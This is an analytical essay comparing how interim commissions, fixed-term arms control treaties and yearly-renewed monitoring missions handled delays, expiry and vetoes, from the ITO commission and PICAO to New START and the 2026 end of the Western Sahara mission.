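The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, provided for an International Seabed Authority to regulate mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The conference that adopted the convention also passed a resolution creating a preparatory commission for the authority and for a new maritime court. The commission first met in March 1983 and was to exist until the end of the first session of the authority's assembly, when it would transfer its property and records to the authority.

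The convention was to take effect twelve months after any 60 states had ratified it. The founders did not state how long they expected this to take. The United States, Britain, West Germany and other industrial countries objected to the mining rules, and most industrial countries stayed out. Developing countries supplied almost all of the first 60 ratifications, and the 60th came in November 1993.

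That ratification set a one-year deadline, after which the convention would take effect without most of the states able to pay for the authority or mine the seabed. Governments had been negotiating changes to the mining rules since 1990, and in July 1994 they concluded an agreement that rewrote much of the disputed part. The convention took effect in November, the assembly met, and the commission's work passed to the authority after nearly twelve years. States that disliked the convention had a reason to bargain because no single state could stop it from taking effect. By contrast, any of the 44 listed states that dislikes the test-ban treaty can keep it from taking effect by not ratifying it.

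The long wait reduced the value of the commission's work. It had spent years drafting mining regulations for a system that the 1994 agreement then altered. Its most practical task was registering seven investors, most of them states or state-backed bodies, who received protected claims that let them explore areas of the seabed before the convention took effect.

The 1994 agreement limited its own interim period more carefully. States could apply it provisionally until it came into force, but provisional application would end on 16 November 1998 if too few of the countries with seabed investments had accepted the agreement by then. It came into force in 1996, so the 1998 deadline never applied.

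### The trade commission that never handed over

The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization was meant to have the shortest life of the four. A UN conference in Havana created it on 24 March 1948 to prepare for the new organisation, which would oversee world trade. Under its founding resolution, the commission would cease to exist when the organisation appointed a director-general, and its property and records would pass to the organisation.

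The conference set easier conditions for entry into force than the test-ban negotiators later did. The charter would take effect once a majority of the governments at Havana had accepted it. If that had not happened within a year, 20 acceptances would be enough. If the charter was still not in force by the end of September 1949, the governments that had accepted it could meet to decide whether to bring it into force anyway. These deadlines imply that the commission was planned to last around 18 months.

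But most governments waited for the United States, the largest trading nation, and Congress never approved the charter. In December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking Congress to approve it. The United States had no formal veto, but without it the others had no reason to join. Lowering the number of ratifications required helps only if the remaining states still want the agreement without those that stay out.

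The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization lasted about 47 years because its staff also served the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The 23 governments that negotiated the GATT in 1947 applied it provisionally from January 1948. They gave it no secretariat because they expected the trade organisation to supply one. The commission's staff did the work instead, paid for by the GATT's members, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995 and took over the staff and assets. The event that was meant to end the commission under its founding clause never occurred, so governments had to negotiate a separate transfer to the WTO.

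| Commission | Event that would end it | Ratifications needed | Planned life | Actual life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Appointment of a director-general | Majority of signatories, later any 20 | About 18 months | About 47 years |
| Law of the sea | End of the assembly's first session | Any 60 | Not stated | Nearly 12 years |
| Chemical weapons | End of the parties' first conference | Any 65 | At least 2 years | 4 years and 4 months |
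| Nuclear test ban | End of the parties' first conference | 44 named states | About 2 years at least | 30 years so far |

### How often organisations stall

Four well-known cases are too few to establish a rate, and other interim bodies had different outcomes. The body that prepared for the World Health Organization lasted from July 1946 to August 1948. The preparatory committee for the UN's maritime organisation waited almost eleven years, under a rule requiring ratification by several states with large merchant fleets.

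Studies of international organisations in general suggest that stalling is common. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined whether international economic organisations were doing what they were founded to do. About 52% were functioning, about 10% were dead, and the remaining 38% were what she called zombies, which still operate but make little progress towards their goals. Gray links an organisation's vitality to the autonomy of its secretariat and its ability to attract good staff.

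Many intergovernmental organisations have also closed outright. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 founded since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist by 2015.

In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra looked for features that help organisations survive. They analysed 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and found that secretariat size was the only significant predictor of whether one died. Organisations with large staffs were better at surviving outside pressure, though this may be partly because governments give large staffs to organisations they already value. Flexibility clauses, which let members adapt an organisation's rules, had no measurable effect.

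None of the three studies separates interim bodies from permanent ones, so the share of interim bodies that end up in limbo is unknown. The studies' categories also do not match limbo exactly. Gray's zombies have usually reached their permanent form but no longer achieve much, whereas the test-ban commission performs most of its tasks but has never reached its permanent form.

### Whether limbo is failure

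The strongest evidence for the commission is that its monitoring network has done what governments wanted. It detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty, argues in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the system is more effective than the negotiators envisioned. No other country has announced a nuclear test since 1998. The network is only partly responsible for that, because the major powers had stopped testing before it existed, but a state considering a secret test has to take into account the risk of detection.

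Without on-site inspections, however, the commission cannot settle a doubtful case. In early 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Kimball says the data from the commission and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive. Small explosions may escape detection, and a weak seismic signal can also come from an earthquake or a chemical explosion.

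Even if the treaty took effect now, inspectors would arrive too late to collect some of the evidence. One of the clearest traces of an underground nuclear explosion is argon-37, a radioactive gas with a half-life of about 35 days. By the time of the American accusation, almost 60 half-lives had passed since the event, so any argon-37 it produced had effectively vanished. Each year of delay may therefore make some suspicions permanently impossible to resolve by this method. Meanwhile, President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to alleged Chinese and Russian tests.

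The commission keeps preparing for inspections that it cannot carry out. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia, as the commission's head, Robert Floyd, explained in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). One team played the inspectors and another the inspected state, with planted evidence and no nuclear material. It was the first exercise on this scale since 2014. The training maintains skills, but much of its value depends on whether nine governments ratify the treaty, and they show little sign of doing so.

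The four cases suggest that the harm done by a long wait depends mainly on whether a body's work is useful before its treaty takes effect. Seismic readings are useful immediately, and so was a secretariat for the GATT. Draft regulations for seabed mining were of little use until there was an authority to apply them, and by then governments had changed the system. The chemical weapons commission left its guidelines unfinished, and a few months of real inspections settled questions that years of drafting had not. A long wait does the least harm to a body that spends its money on working equipment and trained people.

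The test-ban commission should be compared with a fixed-term body as well as with the permanent organisation its founders wanted. If they had given it a ten-year term instead of letting it last until the treaty took effect, it would have expired in November 2006, a month after North Korea's first nuclear test. Members might well have renewed it in the alarm that followed, but the United States was then several years behind with its dues, and any member with a veto could have demanded concessions in return for renewal. Without renewal, the monitoring network would have closed before North Korea's other five tests.

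## Fixed expiry dates

The four commissions that waited for their treaties had no set date to close if the wait went on too long. With a fixed expiry date, a body closes on that date if its members are deadlocked.

The founders have to decide when the body's term begins. Arms control treaties usually count from entry into force, so that slow ratification does not use up the term. In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect only in December 1994, so its 15-year term ended in December 2009. A term counted from signature would have ended in July 2006, when the United States and Russia had barely begun to discuss a successor.

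The founders also have to choose the length of the term and decide whether members may extend it. START I allowed a five-year extension if the parties agreed, and obliged them to meet at least a year before the expiry date to consider one. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* permits an extension of "no more than five years" and requires the parties to discuss it only if one of them raises the matter. Either treaty would end early if a new agreement replaced it, so an extension did not commit the parties to another five years.

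An expiry clause may also name the agreement that will replace the expiring one. The START treaties referred only to a later agreement that nobody had drafted, but the founders of a provisional aviation body in 1944 had already drafted their permanent treaty.

### The provisional aviation organisation

The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) is the clearest example of an interim body with a fixed limit on its life, although it gave technical advice and did not verify compliance. Fifty-two governments sent delegates to Chicago in late 1944 to write common rules for international flight (New Zealand Delegation, 1946). They produced a permanent convention and an interim agreement that created PICAO for the period before the convention took effect.

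According to the copy kept by the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library, the interim agreement provided for PICAO to last until the permanent convention came into force or another conference agreed on other arrangements, but this period could "in no event exceed three years" from the day the agreement took effect. The clause did not provide for an extension.

PICAO's 36-month limit ran from 6 June 1945, the effective date in the State Department's *Aviation. International civil aviation, interim agreement between United States and other Powers* (1946). The convention came into force on 4 April 1947, according to vLex's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), and the permanent International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced PICAO after 22 months.

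The cap probably did not cause this timely handover. According to ICAO's account of the conference, delegates planned an interim council because ratification "might take as long as three years". The cap matched that estimate, which proved a little pessimistic. If the deadline had driven governments to ratify, the last necessary ratifications should have come in early 1948, but they came about a year sooner. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) records that Britain ratified on 1 March 1947, 15 months before the deadline.

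Support for the convention explains PICAO's timely replacement by a permanent body better than the three-year cap does. The convention needed ratification by any 26 states, and the United States, the leading aviation power, ratified in 1946. The 1948 trade charter had no such support. A three-year cap would have closed its interim commission in March 1951, and the GATT's members would have had to find other staff. PICAO never faced that situation, so its history doesn't show what a cap does when the permanent treaty fails to enter into force.

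### The interim nuclear deal with Iran

Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) reached an interim nuclear deal in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months and could be renewed by mutual consent. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and diluted or converted its stock enriched to nearly 20%, which it could have turned into bomb material more quickly than less enriched uranium. Inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day, and gained access to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, Iran received limited sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments.

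Six months was too short to reach a fuller deal, so in July 2014 the parties extended the interim deal to November, and in November they extended it to the end of June 2015. They then added a few days at a time until they reached the fuller deal on 14 July. That deal needed months of preparation before it could take effect, so they kept the interim measures in place until 16 January 2016. The arrangement lasted almost two years instead of the planned six months, and the daily access never lapsed.

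If the interim deal had expired, Iran would immediately have lost its next instalment of sanctions relief, worth about $700 million a month during the extensions, and the six powers would have lost the daily inspection visits and the limits on enrichment. The deal was also easy to extend because it was a political commitment, which the seven governments could prolong without parliamentary ratification. Critics in the US Congress complained that the extensions let Iran collect relief without ever accepting a permanent deal, a common objection to interim arrangements that can be renewed repeatedly.

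The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set different end dates for different checks. Daily access to Natanz was to last 15 years, monitoring of centrifuge parts 20 years and monitoring of uranium ore concentrate 25 years. None of these terms ran its course, and a distant end date does little to stop a party from leaving early. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran ended the additional access in February 2021. Inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

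### Thirteen years at the factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted 13 years from the treaty's entry into force in June 1988. The parties had three years to destroy their missiles and ten more to check that neither was building replacements. The yearly quota of short-notice inspections dropped from 20 in the first three years to 15 and finally 10, as the risk was expected to fall.

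Each side could also keep resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived beside the factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

The INF inspections ended in an orderly way. In December 2000 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states signed procedures for ending the monitoring, which would stop at midnight on 31 May 2001 (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections*, 2000). By then the United States had carried out 540 inspections and the other parties 311, according to an American official quoted by International Information Programs, a State Department office.

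Two kinds of monitoring partly replaced the inspections. Both sides could still watch from space, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* noted. American inspectors also stayed at Votkinsk because START I gave them a separate right to monitor long-range missiles there. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia had a similar right but did not use it, so its inspectors left Utah.

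The ban remained in force for 18 years after inspections ended. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* recounts that the United States withdrew in August 2019 and the treaty ended. Longer inspections might not have prevented this, because the treaty confined inspectors largely to sites that the parties had listed, and the disputed missile came from a manufacturer other than the Votkinsk plant. But once the inspection rights had lapsed, the two governments were left to argue over American intelligence that Washington was reluctant to publish.

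### The gap after START I

Both governments had known START I's expiry date for 15 years, and in 2006 they began talks on what should follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* describes how little the talks achieved. Russia wanted a new binding treaty that kept many of the old definitions. The Bush administration preferred informal visits and voluntary notifications, but Russian officials said their domestic law required a binding agreement for these measures.

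The required meeting on extension took place in November 2008, just after the US presidential election. The outgoing administration left the question to the Obama administration, and formal negotiations began on 24 April 2009, less than eight months before the treaty expired.

Neither side wanted to extend START I as it stood. Russia had developed a missile that could carry three warheads, but START I's rules would have limited it to one. The press reported that Russia planned to deploy the missile as soon as the treaty expired. The US Navy complained that inspections disrupted submarine maintenance, and some American officials did not want to share data from flights used to test missile defences. The extension clause covered the whole treaty, so the parties could not use it to keep the inspections and drop the rules they disliked.

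The Washington Times (2009) reported that negotiators spent the last weeks on a binding "bridging mechanism" that would have kept some checks going, but they missed the deadline. The presidents instead promised to work together in the spirit of the old treaty, without specifying what that would involve.

The United States carried out 659 inspections in Russia under START I, and Russia carried out 481 in the United States, according to Kristensen's *New START Delay*. The last American team visited a mobile missile base near Teykovo on 18 and 19 November 2009, and the last Russian team visited a bomber base in Missouri two weeks later. The Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December. At their average rate of 44 inspections a year, they could have carried out about 50 more in the 14 months before New START took effect. Satellites continued to monitor both arsenals but could not count the warheads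 under a missile's nose cone.

The lapse also left another agreement without verification. In 2002 the two countries had promised to reduce their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. They wrote no verification into that treaty and relied on information gathered under START I, which expired three years before that deadline. The Bush administration had assured the Senate that it would have plenty of time to solve this problem.

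Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired. Ratification took up the remaining ten months of the gap. Supporters in the Senate argued that American inspectors had been absent from Russia for more than a year (Congressional Record, 2010). Kristensen complained that a few senators were using the delay to extract more money for the nuclear weapons complex, and the White House did offer billions of dollars in additional funding. A gap in inspections can therefore give bargaining power to legislators at home as well as to the other party.

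*Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Obama administration could have avoided the gap with a simple five-year extension, which did not need the Senate's consent. But it did need Russia's consent, and Russia would have had to delay its new missile and keep American monitors at Votkinsk. The criticism is more persuasive as a point about timing. An extension agreed in 2008 would have ended when New START took effect, so each side would have put up with the old rules for about 14 months if negotiations had gone as they did. The risk was that without a new treaty those rules would have lasted until 2014.

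Inspections resumed under New START in April 2011, but the treaty did not bring back the resident monitors at Votkinsk. The United States had watched missiles leave that factory for more than two decades, and it permanently lost that source of information.

### New START and its only extension

New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The parties also updated a shared database of their forces every six months and met in a commission to settle questions about compliance.

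They used the permitted extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. This kept the limits in force until February 2026, but no on-site inspections took place during those five years. Both governments had halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* describes how Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending the required data. The United States withheld its own data in response.

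By the time New START expired, most of its verification had already stopped. The State Department had detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but in three successive annual reports it could not confirm that Russia had stayed below 1,550 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Expiry removed the limits, the legal basis for demanding that inspections resume, and the parties' treaty obligation not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

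The parties could not extend the treaty again. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) finds little evidence that they made much effort to replace it during the five-year extension. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government had sent no formal response when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). American officials wanted a broader agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal.

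Russia announced that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In August, Kommersant reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement did not lay out steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. As of December 2026, the United States and Russia have to rely on their own satellites and intelligence to follow each other's arsenals.

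### Why some expiry dates left a gap

| Arrangement | Clock started | Planned term | Extension | Actual end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICAO | June 1945 | At most 3 years | None provided | April 1947 | Permanent organisation |
| Iran interim deal | January 2014 | 6 months | By agreement, used repeatedly | January 2016 | Fuller deal |
| INF inspections | June 1988 | 13 years | None provided | May 2001 | Satellites, and START I monitors at Votkinsk until 2009 |
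| START I | December 1994 | 15 years | 5 years by agreement, unused | December 2009 | No inspections until 2011 |
| New START | February 2011 | 10 years | Up to 5 years, used once | February 2026 | No binding limits or inspections |

In the two clean handovers, a successor was ready to take effect before the old arrangement ended. The aviation delegates finished their permanent convention at the same conference as the interim agreement, so only ratification remained. The negotiators with Iran started without an agreed successor text and missed their first deadline, but they could keep extending the interim measures, first until they reached a deal and then until it took effect. The parties to START I had no comparable interim measures for either stage. Even if they had signed New START on the day the old treaty expired, inspections would still have stopped for months while the new treaty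 was ratified.

Having few parties makes it easier to recover from a missed deadline, as the extensions of a few days in July 2015 showed. But when there are only two parties, either can prevent an extension. Two governments effectively decided the fate of START I and New START, and both treaties lapsed. The aviation convention had far more signatories, but it could take effect without half of them.

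What each party would lose from a lapse seems to matter more than the number of parties. Because the Iran deal provided for instalments and daily visits, a lapse would have hurt both sides within weeks. In 2009, by contrast, the expiry of START I freed Russia to deploy its new missile with three warheads. Neither government had much reason to fear a sudden build-up, since the treaty allowed 6,000 warheads and Russia had only 3,897 under its counting rules. By 2026 no inspectors were left to withdraw, so letting New START expire did less immediate harm than it would have done in 2019. The end of the INF inspections caused little alarm because the parties had destroyed the missiles a decade earlier.

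These differences are only suggestive, because there are just five arrangements and three of them involved the same two powers. States also tend to choose short terms when they expect to succeed quickly. PICAO's founders chose three years because they thought ratification would take no longer, and the negotiators with Iran chose six months because they hoped to conclude a full deal within a year. Short terms may therefore have a good record because governments chose them in favourable conditions, and a short term may not speed things up for founders who expect a long wait.

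*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a fixed five-year term for an agreement that caps the computing power developers may use to train an AI system. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures several times within a single five-year term.

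Finke rates fixed time limits "high" for precedent, which seems generous after START I and New START. The proposal also warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse would use its last months to prepare for rapid expansion. Russia's preparations to deploy its new missile in December 2009 are a close parallel. The two-year extension would also need the parties' agreement, so a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend.

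## Renewal by a fresh vote

Members must hold a renewal vote every year or more often, whereas they usually decide whether to extend a body with a fixed expiry date only once or twice in its life. Each renewal vote gives every veto holder another chance to end the body or demand something for its consent. Since 2017, several international monitoring bodies have closed because Russia refused to renew them, including those that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, observed the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea.

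### How the Security Council renews a mandate

The UN Security Council controlled three of these four bodies. It gives most of its missions a mandate of a year or less. As the expiry date approaches, one member, known to diplomats as the penholder, drafts a resolution to extend the mandate. This role is based on custom rather than a written rule. The penholder circulates the draft and revises it in response to comments, and the vote often takes place in the mandate's last days. Other members can propose amendments or a rival draft. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto to pass. An abstention does not block it, so a permanent member can show displeasure without closing the mission.

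The penholder can also attach new terms to the extension. Members who dislike them must either accept them or risk the mission, so the deadline favours the penholder. *Western Sahara* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, identifies the United States as the penholder on Western Sahara. Russia resented this arrangement well before it used its veto. In an *Explanation of Vote* on an earlier abstention, Russia's UN mission complained that the Americans had ignored all of its proposals, including compromises.

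The Council created the Western Sahara mission in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the former Spanish colony, and the Polisario Front, which wants independence. The mission was also supposed to organise a referendum on the territory's future, but it never took place because the two sides could not agree on who was eligible to vote. The Council renewed the mission more than 60 times, usually for a few months to a year. In January 1999 it extended the mission by only two weeks.

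By the 2020s the arguments at renewal were mostly about the politics of the dispute. Security Council Report (2024) noted recurring disagreement over human rights language. The UN's human rights office had been unable to visit Western Sahara for nine consecutive years. Algeria, which supports the Polisario Front, tried and failed to amend the 2024 text, then refused to take part in the vote. In 2025 the United States drafted a more consequential term, calling for negotiations based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. The draft also asked for a strategic review of the mission within six months.

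The voting record showed some early signs of trouble. The last unanimous renewal was in 2017, according to Security Council Report (2025). The United Nations' *Security Council Extends UN Mission for Referendum in Western Sahara* (2024) records 12 votes for the extension in 2024, and the United Nations account of the 2025 meeting records 11. Russia abstained both times.

### Two drafts that would have kept the Western Sahara mission

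The first US draft for the 2026 renewal would have halved the mission's staff and ended peacekeeping on 30 April 2027, according to *Sahara Draft Text Ends UN Force on 30 April* (The Rio Times, 2026). Some Council members objected. A single anonymous UN source in *US revises Sahara resolution draft, retains Moroccan autonomy plan* (El Masaiti, 2026) said the United States then removed the automatic cuts and gave more prominence to the UN envoy. The revised draft kept Morocco's plan as the sole basis for negotiations.

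The revised draft extended the mission to 31 October 2027, according to García's (2026) unofficial Spanish translation, *Proyecto de resolución de EEUU ante la ONU*. It dropped the word "Referendum" from the mission's name and asked the Secretary-General to propose a smaller military component by the end of January. *Sáhara Occidental* (Observer, 2026), a campaign website's preview of the vote, reports that the final version matched this draft in substance. Russia's rival draft extended the existing mandate to the same date without new terms.

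The Council voted on both texts on 30 October 2026, the day before the mandate expired. The American draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026). The Russian draft won three votes, with the United States against and 11 members abstaining. Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) makes clear that the Russian draft was six votes short and would have failed anyway, though some accounts call the American vote a second veto. Lederer also reported that the American text would have ended peacekeeping in April 2027, but that provision seems to come from the earlier draft, since Western Sahara Resource Watch's *When countries defend self-determination while voting against it* and Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* both describe the text put to the vote as a one-year extension.

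At least 12 of the 15 members therefore voted for a text that would have continued the mission for a year, but they disagreed about the terms of the extension. According to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026), the American delegate called the status quo unacceptable, while the Russian delegate said the American text imposed one-sided solutions and called his vote "a life-saving veto, so to speak". Even some supporters of the American draft disliked its terms. Western Sahara Resource Watch, which campaigns for Sahrawi self-determination, points out that Denmark and Latvia voted for it and then denied that they had endorsed Moroccan sovereignty.

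Morocco had little reason to help find a compromise, because it did not mind losing the mission. *Morocco Closes Minurso Chapter After Russian Veto* (Al Mouahidi, 2026) reports that Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, said his government knew days in advance that Russia would veto the text and chose not to renegotiate. Morocco welcomed the outcome even though the vetoed text favoured it, and it expects the closure to end the Council's regular review of the territory. The Polisario Front and its ally Algeria regretted the decision. Adopting the American draft might also have damaged the mission, since the Polisario Front had warned the Council that it would then leave the peace process.

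The mandate of the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara expired at midnight on 31 October, and the mission went into liquidation the next day. About 160 military observers and 180 civilian and affiliated staff have to leave, and the UN is closing about 13 sites, according to the Associated Press's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026). The mission had a budget of more than $62 million for 2026–27. Gaston, a researcher at the United Nations University, warns that the UN is losing its capacity to monitor the ceasefire line and calm incidents there while the dispute remains unresolved.

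It is debatable how much monitoring the closure ended. The ceasefire broke down in 2020, and Bourita said that only 43 of the mission's 157 military personnel worked east of the long sand wall that separates the two sides. He had an obvious interest in making the mission look useless, but the referendum had been stalled for decades, despite 35 years of renewals.

### Syria, Ukraine and North Korea

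In the other three cases Russia refused to renew a body that was reporting on Russia itself or on one of its allies.

In August 2015 the Council voted unanimously to create a joint mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, with a one-year term, to determine who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. OPCW fact-finders could already establish whether an attack had occurred, but their mandate did not let them assign blame. The Council renewed the mechanism twice in the autumn of 2016, first for less than three weeks while members negotiated and then for a year. By then the investigators had blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas.

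The next renewal coincided with the mechanism's most important report, on a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia wanted the Council to see the report before voting. The United States called the vote on 24 October 2017, two days before the report came out, and Russia vetoed the extension. The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town or taken samples at the airbase from which the attacking aircraft had allegedly taken off.

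The Council then voted on three more texts in two days. On 16 November, Russia vetoed a second American draft. A text that Russia supported, which would have renewed the mechanism but made it re-examine its findings, won only four votes that day. On 17 November, twelve members voted for a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days so that talks could continue. Russia vetoed that as well, and the mechanism closed.

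In Ukraine the monitors worked for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The OSCE sent its civilian monitoring mission in March 2014 for six months and renewed it eight times, for six months or a year at a time. Hundreds of monitors patrolled both sides of the front line in the east and published daily reports on shelling and the movement of heavy weapons. They evacuated after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. When the mandate ran out on 31 March, Russia refused to join a consensus to extend it, and there was no recorded vote. Russian officials had long accused the monitors of bias towards Kyiv. Poland, which chaired the OSCE that year, said that Russia's position left it no choice but to close the mission.

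Renewal would have made little immediate difference in Ukraine, because the monitors had already left and the ceasefire they were observing no longer existed. But the lapse left the OSCE without a mission to send back, and it may also have made the mission's local employees more vulnerable. Separatist authorities detained three of them in April 2022, and courts later sentenced them to long prison terms, although the OSCE insisted that they had immunity.

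The panel of experts on North Korea lasted longer than the Syrian and Ukrainian bodies. The Council set it up in June 2009 to collect evidence on violations of its sanctions and renewed it 14 times, for roughly a year each time. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the text. Russia's ambassador said the panel had lost its objectivity. He also wanted the sanctions themselves to lapse unless the Council renewed them every year, which the United States and its allies would not accept. By then the panel was examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine.

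The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so the United States, Britain or France can block their removal with a reverse veto. The panel that monitored the sanctions needed a fresh vote every year. Russia could therefore end the monitoring by itself but could not lift the sanctions, and it tried to use its power over the panel to gain influence over the sanctions. Russia would have had less to bargain with if the Council had set the same default rule for the panel and the sanctions.

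| Body | Term | Renewals | Final vote (for–against–abstaining) | Russia's stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mechanism, Syria | 1 year | 2 | 12–2–1 in November 2017, vetoed | Flawed investigation |
| OSCE mission, Ukraine | 6 months to 1 year | 8 | No consensus in March 2022 | Had long alleged bias |
| Expert panel, North Korea | About 1 year | 14 | 13–1–1 in March 2024, vetoed | Lost objectivity, and no end date for sanctions |
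| Mission in Western Sahara | 2 weeks to 1 year | More than 60 | 11–1–3 in October 2026, vetoed | One-sided political terms |

Members renewed these four bodies more than 80 times before the refusals that ended them. Refusals are therefore uncommon even among bodies that eventually closed this way, but the chance that a body will be refused at some point grows with the number of votes it faces.

Other permanent members have also blocked renewals, sometimes over quarrels unrelated to the mission. In February 1999, a few weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed an extension of the UN force there, saying that it was no longer needed. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia to protect American peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court. The Council kept the mission going with extensions of a few days, gave peacekeepers from states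 outside the court a one-year exemption in July, and then renewed the mission. Russia ended the UN observer mission in Georgia in June 2009 in a dispute much like the one over Western Sahara. It had recognised two breakaway regions as independent states after the 2008 war, and it objected to wording that affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity.

### The Iraq inspectors, who needed no renewal

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) had no expiry date. The Council created it in December 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It replaced an inspectorate that had left Iraq a year earlier. Eleven members voted for the resolution, while China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained.

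Iraq did not admit the new inspectors for nearly three years. UNMOVIC used the time to recruit and train staff, study the old inspectorate's files and buy satellite images, so UNMOVIC was ready when Iraq gave way under threat of war. The Council passed a tougher inspection resolution on 8 November 2002, and inspections began on 27 November. Over the next 16 weeks UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

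UNMOVIC's inspectors never returned to Iraq. The United States and its allies searched for weapons with their own teams, which found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC kept its office in New York, continued to analyse satellite images and sent the Security Council a report every three months. Ending its mandate required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and Russia wanted a formal conclusion about Iraq's disarmament first. The Council ended the mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none. Russia abstained, saying that the question of Iraq's weapons still had no clear answer.

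UNMOVIC carried out inspections for less than four months of its seven and a half years. That ratio makes a weak case for open-ended mandates, but the two long periods without inspections were quite different. Before the inspections, UNMOVIC was preparing for work that it then did at short notice. A yearly vote might well have ended it while Iraq was still refusing entry, since three permanent members had declined to support its creation. After March 2003 it had almost nothing left to do, and a renewal vote in 2004 would probably have closed it three years earlier with little lost.

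### Substitutes after a refusal

Governments that lose a renewal vote can try to continue the work through another body. Seven months after the veto on renewing the North Korea panel, eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team exists by agreement among these governments, so no outsider can close it.

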